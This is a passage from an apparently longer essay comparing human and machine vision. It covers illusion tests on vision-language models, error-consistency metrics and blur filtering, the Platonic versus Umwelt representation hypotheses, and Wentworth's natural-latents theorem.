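A correct answer about a famous figure may come from memory. To test this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, took 27 classic illusions and made altered versions in which the right answer flips, for instance because two circles that used to be equal now differ in size. They counted a model as correct only if it answered properly both when asked whether the two things were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-5, a model from 2025, was right on 91.72% of the originals and 4.45% of the altered versions. When the researchers removed the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion, it scored 96.55% and 52.24%. The drop was thus about twice as large with the famous figure present:

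(91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

The average scores hide this difference. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.09%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.52% on the originals and 50.66% on the altered versions. Sun and colleagues also told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, its score then rose by 64 points on the altered pictures and fell by 84 on the originals, which looks more like a change of default answer than better perception. GPT-5's earlier answer of "same" was physically correct for the originals, but it apparently had little to do with the picture.

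Watanabe asked about facts and appearances separately, so each picture has two right answers. The study used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some showed the usual illusion, some reversed it, and some left out the parts that cause it. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a total of 460,800 answers about these drawings, under eight kinds of instruction ranging from a false hint to the full truth.

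Sonnet gave the illusory answer to less than 1% of the factual questions. It kept giving illusory answers about appearance even after Watanabe told it the truth. With extended thinking on, Sonnet chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side. Recognising a famous figure can't fully explain this, because the answers tended to change sides when the illusion was switched to the other side.

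For some figures, though, the models' answers seem to come entirely from recognition. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle between three notched discs. When the notches face outwards, people see no triangle, but 90% to 100% of the models' answers still included one. Watanabe acknowledges that even the better results could come from learning how people describe such pictures. A model might also predict human reports without having any internal state that resembles a percept, and these tests examine only its answers. Watanabe tested no people, so "how it looks" here means how it looks to the typical viewer in the research literature.

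### Measuring shared mistakes

Illusions are a small and unusual set of pictures, so researchers compare people and models more broadly by looking at their mistakes in ordinary object recognition. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those mistakes match, because two observers who are each right 72% of the time may fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*. It measures whether two observers err on the same items, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies.

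Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the observers' errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Let c_obs be the share on which this actually happens. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. The table compares four imaginary models with a person who is right 72% of the time.

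| Model | Accuracy | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Makes half of the person's errors and no others | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.658 | 0.59 |
| Makes exactly the person's errors | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.597 | 1 |
| Makes as many errors as the person, unrelated to theirs | 0.72 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0 |

The model with an accuracy of 0.86 is right on all the pictures the person gets right (72%) and wrong on half of those the person gets wrong (14%), so the two agree on 86% of the pictures. Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.86 + 0.28 × 0.14 = 0.658, so κ is (0.86 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658) = 0.59.

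A score of 0 can therefore mean that a model has human-level accuracy but different weaknesses, or that it has no weaknesses. A high score also does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps.

Kappa is also unaffected by which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person labels the husky a wolf and a model labels it a teapot, they count as agreeing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measure of whether two observers who are both wrong choose the same label. On moderately distorted pictures, several models came close to people on this measure, but their error consistency with people stayed below that between people.

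Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks with people and found that the networks shared more errors with one another than people did. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the consistency between the networks' errors and people's was close to zero.

### Blurring the picture

Later models did better, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that suggests one reason for the remaining gap. The test used existing human answers to a speeded task. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to cut short further processing, and then chose among 16 categories such as "dog", "car" and "clock". Many of the pictures had added noise, altered colours or other distortions. People were right 72% of the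 time, and their average error consistency with one another was 0.43.

The researchers gave the same pictures to a version of CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions. It was right 78% of the time, and its error consistency with people was 0.28. They then blurred every picture before the network saw it and changed nothing else. Error consistency rose to 0.37, and accuracy fell to 72%, the same as people's. When a picture's shape and texture suggested different objects, people who chose one of the two went by shape 96% of the time. Blurring raised the network's figure from 60% to 96%.

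The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing also lose fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. When Wolff and colleagues replaced the blur with a filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to contrast, error consistency was almost as high, at 0.365. When they used an optimisation procedure to search for the best filter, the result was another kind of blur, with an error consistency of 0.38.

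So some of the mismatch between the network and people arose because the network had a sharper picture, not because the two differed in their concepts or in how they reason about objects. The network became more human-like when the researchers took information away. The human target is also oddly specific, because these people had 200 milliseconds. With more time they would make fewer mistakes, and a model that matched them at 200 milliseconds would no longer match them.

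### The best possible scores

A very accurate model can't score highly on error consistency. Against the person in the table, a model that is right 97.2% of the time can reach at most 0.14, even if all its errors are ones that the person also makes. Wolff and colleagues worked out the corresponding limit for the whole set of pictures and people. If p is the model's accuracy, q is one person's accuracy and r is the share of pictures that both get right, then

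κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq).

For a given number of correct answers, p and q are fixed, so only r can vary. The ideal model is right on the pictures that people tend to get right. More exactly, each picture gets a weight that reflects which people got it right, and the ideal model answers the pictures with the highest weights correctly and the rest incorrectly. Wolff and colleagues repeated this for every possible number of correct answers and combined the results across all kinds of distortion.

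The highest attainable error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum falls toward 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

A model can score 0.674, even though people average only 0.43 with one another, by making the errors people share and leaving out their individual ones. Suppose three people look at ten pictures. All three fail on pictures 1 and 2, and each also fails on one picture that the others get right. Any two of them agree on eight pictures, which gives a κ of 0.52. A model that fails only on pictures 1 and 2 agrees with each person on nine, which gives a κ of 0.74. The ideal "human" model under this measure thus has a pattern of errors that may belong to no actual human.

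The limit explains only a small part of the current mismatch. A model with 78% accuracy could score as much as 0.84 against the single person in the table, far above the 0.28 that CLIP scored against real people before the blurring. Such a model could make much more human-like errors without becoming less accurate.

### Do more accurate models match people less?

For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual areas better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this trend has reversed. On one set of recordings, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then worsened as accuracy kept rising. A network from 2023 that outperformed people at labelling objects predicted these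 recordings no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that help identify the object, and compared their marks with the parts that most influenced each network's answer. The best match came from a network of middling accuracy, and more accurate networks matched people's marks less closely. Some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks, which can improve a network's score but aren't the features people mark.

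Similarity judgements show a comparable pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of distorted versions of 25 pictures, with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. It measured the distance between a network's activations for each original picture and for each distorted version. Among networks of one common design, these distances correlated less well with the human ratings when the networks were larger, had trained for longer or were more accurate.

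A plausible reason is that a network learning to name objects benefits from ignoring details that don't change what the object is, such as the grain in a photograph of a dog, while a person judging how different two pictures look should notice them. This explanation fits well with the finding that the match was worse for networks trained on more heavily altered pictures, since that training teaches a network to disregard such changes.

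Other results show that the decline is not inevitable. Before the blurring experiment, very large models trained on huge image collections had some of the best error-consistency scores. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports training vision models both to label pictures correctly and to imitate human explanations of the labels. The models adopted more human-like strategies and became more accurate. Linsley and colleagues found that training networks to rely on the image parts that people had marked also improved the networks' match with monkey neurons. Researchers can also train models on human similarity judgements.

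The training task affects how closely a network matches people, separately from its accuracy. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept a network's design and data the same and varied only its task, from purely labeling pictures to purely modeling which pictures are likely to occur. In all six comparisons, networks trained on a mixture of the two tasks matched people best. So the decline seems to result at least partly from how researchers have pursued accuracy, and it could be reversed without sacrificing accuracy.

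### Errors and concepts

Matching human errors is different because it conflicts with accuracy however the model is trained. Suppose a person labels 72% of a set of pictures correctly. A model that gets exactly the same pictures right and wrong must also score 72%. To score higher, it must correctly label at least one picture that the person gets wrong, and so it no longer matches all of the person's errors.

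Sharing human concepts doesn't impose this trade-off, because the correct answer to a question framed in those concepts still depends on the world. The answer key for the 200-millisecond task consists of human categories, so a model with a perfect score would sort every picture into "dog", "car" or "clock" just as people do when they have enough time to look. It would share the concepts completely and have an error consistency of 0.

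The distinction is less clear when a concept comes with false beliefs. Someone who counts whales as fish may expect them to have gills. A model can learn to use "fish" as this person does without expecting whales to have gills, but it will have to keep track of the difference. A model with only human concepts might also miss features that people cannot see.

A model can represent human percepts and similarity judgements and still be accurate if it treats them as facts about people, separate from the facts about the picture. The two goals still conflict when a single answer has to describe both the picture and how people see it, or when the same distances between activations have to reflect the grain in a photograph and also be unaffected by it.

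Differences between people also matter less for concepts than for errors. Russian has separate words for light blue and dark blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". A model that distinguishes the two shades can choose the right word in either language, whereas a model with only the English category could not choose between the Russian words. A model can therefore share both groups' concepts by keeping the finer distinction. But if one person mistakes a husky for a wolf and another correctly calls it a dog, no single answer will match both.

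## Whether capable models converge on one representation

If all capable systems come to represent the world in the same way, builders may hardly need to choose between representing the world as it is and representing it as humans perceive it. People are capable systems too, so a model that captured the world well enough would also represent it much as people do. This argument depends on three separate claims: that different models' representations converge, that they converge with people's, and that the shared representation is accurate. Most experiments test only the first claim.

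### The Platonic hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same things, and a network that learns enough from either will come to represent those things.

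Their best-known test compares vision networks with language models. A vision network processes 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and a language model processes the captions. For each picture, the researchers list the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. They then do the same for its caption among the other captions. If V and T are the two lists for one item, its score is

|V ∩ T| / 10,

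the share of neighbours that the lists have in common. The average over all items is 1 if the two networks agree about every neighbour, and about 0.01 if they have nothing to do with each other. Better language models scored higher with vision networks, but the scores rose only as far as 0.16. An average item therefore shared between one and two of its ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, the ones that performed well on more tasks were also more alike.

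"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. If there is one best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Deep networks also tend to fit their data in simple ways, which rules out many complicated alternatives that a large network could otherwise use. The first reason resembles the case of the frog with two goals. The second assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what the critics dispute.

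Huh and colleagues also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. Events occur one after another, and every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

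where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two together. Suppose a dog is present in 10% of moments, a lead in 4% and both in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.4%, so the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. A network that learns from text arrives at the same 1.6, because giving events new names doesn't change how often they coincide.

Real captions do not contain the same information as the pictures they describe. The caption "a dog on a lead" fits thousands of different photographs, and Huh and colleagues concede that an image could hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. They found that more detailed captions raised the neighbour score, as one would expect if missing information was lowering it.

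### Correcting for size

Researchers also use measures that compare the complete tables of similarities. One of the most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If K and M are the tables for two networks, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²),

where the sums include each item paired with itself. A score of 1 means that the tables have the same pattern.

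*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks score higher on such measures even when they have nothing in common. This happens because an item's similarity to itself is large and positive in every table, so any two tables match along the diagonal. In wide networks, whose activations contain many numbers, the diagonal outweighs the rest of the table. If two networks produced d random numbers for each of n items, their CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.20 when d is 256 and 0.80 when d is 4,096.

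Network depth inflates the scores further. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers require 768 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the higher the top score is likely to be by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when the data contain no relationship to find:

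1. Compute the score, s, with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions so that the matches are random, and compute the score again. Do this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold, τ. If the pictures and captions were unrelated, the real score would exceed this threshold no more than 5% of the time.
4. Replace s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below the threshold.

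When the reported score is the highest found in a search over layers, they repeat the whole search after each shuffle so that the threshold also accounts for the search.

Suppose two narrow networks have a similarity score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and two wide ones have a score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80. The corrected score is 0.25 for both pairs, so the wide pair's original score was more than twice as high only because those networks are larger.

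Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance, about k/(n − 1) of the k nearest neighbours, does not depend on the networks' width. As language models improved, they and the vision networks became more similar in which items they represented as close together, but not in how close those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and named it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, since networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

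Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1% of the collection, and in a small collection even the closest item may not be very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the lists at ten neighbours but enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The method itself doesn't explain the fall, because pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When the researchers instead always took the closest 1%, the score for pictures and text barely changed.

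Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both networks may pick the only other car as the closest match. In a large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. Richer captions increased agreement until they reached between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision networks. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them.

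They also repeated the original test with newer language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those of 2024 did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with the vision network. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision network stayed the same, so the test did not show what happens when language and vision models both improve.

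### What networks share before and after training

A similarity score needs a second baseline, the similarity between untrained networks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for untrained versions with random parameters.

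Usama and Chang did not correct these scores for width, but the untrained networks also scored higher than the trained ones (0.592 against 0.435) on a neighbour measure that width hardly affects. They attribute the high initial similarity to the models' shared design. Two untrained networks pass the same words through the same kinds of operation, so they can produce similar patterns without any information about what the words mean. Training then makes the models less similar as each develops its own ways of processing the problems.

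This makes a high score poor evidence that two networks have discovered the same facts, but it doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, who compared trained models of different ability. Other results from the study support this caution. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must do similar things, while a science question can be answered correctly in several ways. Two larger models, of 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern, though both date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

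The networks were also much more similar in the layers that take in a problem (0.875) than in those that produce an answer (0.274). If models are similar mostly in how they encode their input, we need to explain why different inputs would lead to similar encodings.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer an explanation of convergence based on a common hierarchy. They invented pairs of languages in which a hidden tree generates each sentence. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on down to the visible words. The two languages in a pair share rules at the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. The design is meant to resemble how an English sentence and a Polish one can report the same event in different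 words.

The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work upwards from the visible words to the likely hidden symbols, then back down to the next word. The middle of this computation involves the shared symbols and both ends involve the language's own, so a network that works this way should process translations most similarly in its middle layers. Trained networks did so, even when one had seen only the first language and the other only the second. The similarity was weaker when the languages shared fewer levels, and almost absent when the training set was too small for the networks to learn the upper rules. In OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, the similarity between English and Polish also rose and then fell across the layers.

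Under the theory, representations can also be arranged similarly without sharing a code. A probe that found a hidden symbol from one language's activations often failed on the other's, even inside a single network, unless the training data included sentences that mixed the two languages. So a researcher may have to decode two networks separately even if they organise their information alike.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain why networks might agree on which objects are near each other but not on the exact distances between them. They suppose that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, such as "furry" or "barks". Different networks can give these attributes different weights, which changes the distances. But the objects that share most attributes with a husky will be near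 it in every good network. They also found that models agreed more closely about common words than about rare ones, presumably because each model had seen more examples of the common ones.

In both accounts, models converge because of shared structure in the data. We know where the structure in the artificial languages comes from because the researchers put it there. In English and Polish, the upper levels might correspond to events in the world or to the way people think about events, and the theory fits both possibilities equally well.

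### Accuracy and agreement with people

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks trained on text, pictures and sound share a common structure. They treat the accuracy of this structure as a separate question, on which they take no position, and they reject the claim that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. In one of their examples, a language model places "dragon" near the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and a vision network does the same with pictures. The networks agree even though dragons do not exist.

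Some agreement between models reflects human perception as well as the world. Ramidi and Scharp borrow an experiment from John Locke in which someone warms one hand, chills the other and puts both into the same bowl of water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the chilled one. Models that learn how people use "hot" and "cold" may well agree with one another, partly because they have all learned the same thing about how human skin senses temperature.

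Networks can also make the same mistake. If two networks both respond to horses at dusk as they do to dogs, they score high on a similarity measure. Landau and Keren object that such a score does not reveal the mistake.

The reverse can happen too, as the two equivalent descriptions of the checkerboard tiles show. Suppose two networks each record a tenth of the amount of light falling on each tile. Network 1 also records the percentage of light that the tile's paint reflects, while Network 2 also records the full amount of light leaving the tile.

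| Tile | Network 1 | Nearest tile | Network 2 | Nearest tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dark paint, full light) | (10, 20) | C | (10, 20) | B |
| B (light paint, shadow) | (4, 50) | C | (4, 20) | A |
| C (light paint, full light) | (10, 50) | B | (10, 50) | A |

Each tile's nearest neighbour differs between the two networks, so they score 0 when only one neighbour per tile is compared, even though both are completely accurate. A low score may therefore mean that two systems arrange the same facts differently, which could partly explain the drop that Koepke and colleagues found.

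According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the Platonic hypothesis implies that if brains share the ideal representation, whatever moves models towards it should also make them more like brains. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, tested this by using the activations of vision networks to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Networks that were better at recognising objects resembled one another more and also predicted the scans better. In some higher visual areas, the typical network reached about 60% of the best score that the noise in the scans allows.

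This is hard to reconcile with Linsley and colleagues' finding that, past a certain accuracy, more accurate networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons less well. The studies used different species, recording methods and sets of networks, any of which might explain the conflict. Neither study gives much reason to expect the remaining gap to close by itself. Vision networks also usually train on photographs like those in Yu's study, so a good match may depend on the networks and the people having had similar visual experience.

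### The Umwelt hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues base their explanation on this dependence. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but does not see red. According to the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its constraints: its sensors, body, goals, energy supply and experience. On this view, two systems' representations agree only as far as their constraints overlap.

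On the Platonic view, there is one best representation, and systems that depart from it are incomplete or wrong, each possibly in its own way. Bosch and colleagues argue that real differences are too orderly to be explained as gaps or errors. Bogong moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars, migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people. It would be odd to say these animals have failed to reach a common standard, when their differences allow them to live as they do.

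More detail is not always better. To see the whole visual field as sharply as the small central area, a human would need a brain about ten times larger. An animal fleeing a blurred shape that is rushing towards it may also do better with a fast, crude response than a slow, precise one. A system with limited time and energy has to discard some detail, and what it can safely discard depends on what it needs to do.

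Bosch and colleagues argue that artificial networks agree as much as they do because nearly all of them have a human Umwelt. People took the training photographs, usually of places where people live, chose what to put in the frame, wrote the captions and named the categories. Researchers also borrowed parts of the networks' design from the brain, and they keep the designs that do well on tasks people care about. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans.

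Even recording equipment is suited to human perception. Ramidi and Scharp point out that an ordinary photograph records only wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, and that compression discards details people tend not to notice. Sound recordings likewise cover the range of human hearing. A network trained on such files, however large, has no access to the ultraviolet pattern on a petal.

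One of the Platonic hypothesis's own examples may show this effect. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and another from language models. The maps were roughly alike, and both resembled a standard colour chart whose distances follow human judgements of how much colours differ. This is good evidence that pictures and text can lead to the same structure, but that structure reflects human colour vision. Cameras record red, green and blue because the eye has three types of colour receptor, so two paints can reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same to a person and to a camera. Networks trained on photographs would represent these paints as the same colour, even though a spectrometer would measure a difference between them.

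### The realist's answer

A realist can accept most of this. The ultraviolet pattern is on the petal whether or not anyone sees it, so the bee and the person each perceive part of what is there. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems with different information can agree only as far as their information overlaps. A system with both kinds of sensor, and enough tasks that depend on both, would benefit from representing everything that either observer does.

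The realist can also ask why the constraints overlap. People choose where to point a camera, but shadows fall on the side of an object away from the lamp whatever they choose. Bosch and colleagues themselves mention that sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. The simplest explanation for such different senses leading to the same variable is that the obstacle exists. Doshi and colleagues' theory describes how a hidden cause of this kind could produce similar representations in networks that share no training data.

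Bosch and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would come to represent the world as people do, because it would still have a bee's body and goals. They accept that an enormous model might combine every Umwelt. But they argue that it would still need some way to select what matters for the task, and that only parts of it would resemble any particular animal.

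The two sides are partly talking about different things. The realist has a good case that capable systems will come to have much of the same information, provided that their sensors can supply it and their goals require it. The experiments mostly measure how systems arrange that information, and there the agreement is coarse. For the choice between the two targets, the arrangement matters a great deal. A model might have all the information a person has about a scene without grouping it into anything the person would recognise, and people and models that share broad categories could still differ on exactly the details that a user asks about. (A theorem on shared latent variables asks when two systems must have a concept in common, without comparing distances at all.)

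### Changing the data

An experiment could distinguish between the two hypotheses by varying what current networks have in common. Researchers would train one group of networks on ordinary photographs and text, and another on data not selected for human interest, such as sonar, recordings from drifting ocean sensors, or images that divide light into dozens of wavelength bands. They would then make both groups larger and more capable, and compare them on the same large collections of scenes, correcting for size. If the groups became steadily more alike, that would support the Platonic hypothesis. If each became more uniform but stayed distinct from the other, the result would resemble the separate clusters that Bosch and colleagues predict. They call for sampling a wider range of data, designs and training tasks, but do not report such a test themselves.

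Such a comparison would still show only whether the networks' representations match. To find out whether they are accurate, researchers need to know the true state of the scene. Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a virtual world that produces pictures, sounds and descriptions from variables the experimenters control. The experimenters could then remove data from one source or add noise to it and see which variables the networks recover. The artificial languages of Doshi and colleagues are already a little like this, since they contain no human text and the researchers know every hidden symbol. But the two languages share their upper rules by design, so both hypotheses predict that the networks' representations will match. The programmer of a virtual world also has to choose its variables, and may choose the ones that people find natural.

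In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a vision network on different kinds of images, including satellite pictures and microscope images of cells, and compared them with recordings from human brains. The largest networks trained on the most human-centred photographs matched the brain recordings best. This is what the Umwelt hypothesis predicts about agreement with people. A realist could reply that a network trained on cell images has had little chance to learn about streets and faces, and might catch up if trained on broader data. Comparing the networks with brains also doesn't show whether the satellite and cell networks would come to agree with each other as they improved, which is where the two hypotheses differ most.

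## When two observers must share a concept

Similarity scores depend on how a system arranges its information, so two accurate networks can disagree about every tile's nearest neighbour. Another approach is to look for concepts that two observers must both be able to recover if they predict the world equally well, however they arrange their information. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks there are many such concepts and that people already use most of them.

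Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the observation that a small summary usually captures whatever about one part of the world is relevant to things far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room can learn little about their motion beyond the temperature and pressure. The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims: that the world allows compact summaries like these, that many kinds of mind come to use them, and that most human concepts are among them. The first claim could be true even if the others are false. The experiments on whether networks converge bear mainly on the second. The mathematics addresses the narrower question of when one observer's concept must be recoverable from another's.

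### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, watch someone flip a coin 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Beforehand, they consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the coin's bias, its long-run share of heads. The bias is a latent variable, which an observer can't see directly but infers to explain what they do see. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set out two conditions that a latent variable Λ can meet.

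Λ mediates between the batches if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The coin's bias meets this condition exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 700 heads in the first batch will expect about 700 in the second, but someone who already knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

Λ is redundant if either batch is enough to work it out, so that there are two functions for which

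Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The bias approximately meets this condition. For a nearly fair coin, either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016 (one standard deviation). The result of the first flip fails the condition, because an observer with the first batch can look it up, but an observer with only the second can just estimate how likely heads was.

A natural latent meets both conditions. A typical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any small region of the gas, and given the temperature, the motions of molecules in distant regions are almost independent.

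### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. Bob's may look nothing like Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle calculate hers. They prove this with diagrams of probabilistic dependence, but in the exact case the reasoning comes down to a few steps:

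1. Alice can calculate her latent from either batch, and the two results always agree.
2. Bob makes the same predictions about the batches, so in his model the two results always agree as well.
3. Suppose that some value of Bob's latent left two possibilities open for Alice's, "high" and "low". Given that value, either batch might indicate high and either might indicate low.
4. Bob's latent mediates, so the batches are independent given its value. There would then be some chance that the first batch indicates high and the second low.
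5. Step 2 rules this out, so each value of Bob's latent must settle the value of Alice's.

If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. They may differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but they carry the same information.

Redundancy is also necessary for Alice to get this guarantee. Bob might simply use the complete record of the first batch as his latent. That record mediates, because once he has it, seeing the first batch again can't help him predict the second. He must therefore be able to calculate Alice's latent from the first batch alone. Since he could have used the second batch instead, he must be able to calculate it from that one alone too.

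The theorem helps a little in deciding which variables a model should use. Suppose the two batches are photographs of one painted tile, taken on two days with unrelated weather. With enough photographs from either day and some knowledge of typical daylight, an observer can work out the paint's reflectance, and given the reflectance, the two sets are independent. The observer may still describe each photograph by the light falling on the tile and the light leaving it, but if they account for why the two days' photographs are alike, the reflectance must be recoverable from their description.

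### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so we need to measure how far they fall short. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the information that the batches still share once we know Bob's latent, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing the first or the second batch. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is then at most

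ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives a bound of this kind from standard facts about information. Once Bob's latent is known, the first batch can resolve all but at most ε₁ of the remaining uncertainty about Alice's. The part it can resolve consists of information that the two batches still share, at most ε_med, and information missing from the second batch, at most ε₂.

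In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Alice's latent is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch fully determines it. The second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all from cases where the coin is close to fair. Bob's latent is the coin's bias, which mediates exactly between the two batches. The paper's general bound is 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice, but adding the two errors separately gives 0.058 bits.

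The median is redundant but a poor mediator, because it accounts for less than one of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The table gives approximate errors, in bits, for four possible summaries of the coin.

| Summary | Uncertainty left by the less informative batch | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the first flip | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Median of the first batch | 0.06 | 2.9 |
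| Bias to the nearest 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Bias to the nearest 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.01 |

The bias to two decimal places explains almost everything the batches have in common, but neither batch is long enough to determine it that precisely. Rounding to one decimal place is a reasonable compromise. With more flips, the observers could round more finely, and the rounded bias would explain a growing share of what the batches have in common, but the errors at the best level of rounding would stay about the same size. So even a coin's bias, a standard example of a natural latent, is only an approximate one.

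### Better instruments and different predictions

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about the two batches, but they can disagree about everything else. Bob may have instruments that Alice lacks, and this becomes a problem when those instruments change his predictions about the things they both observe.

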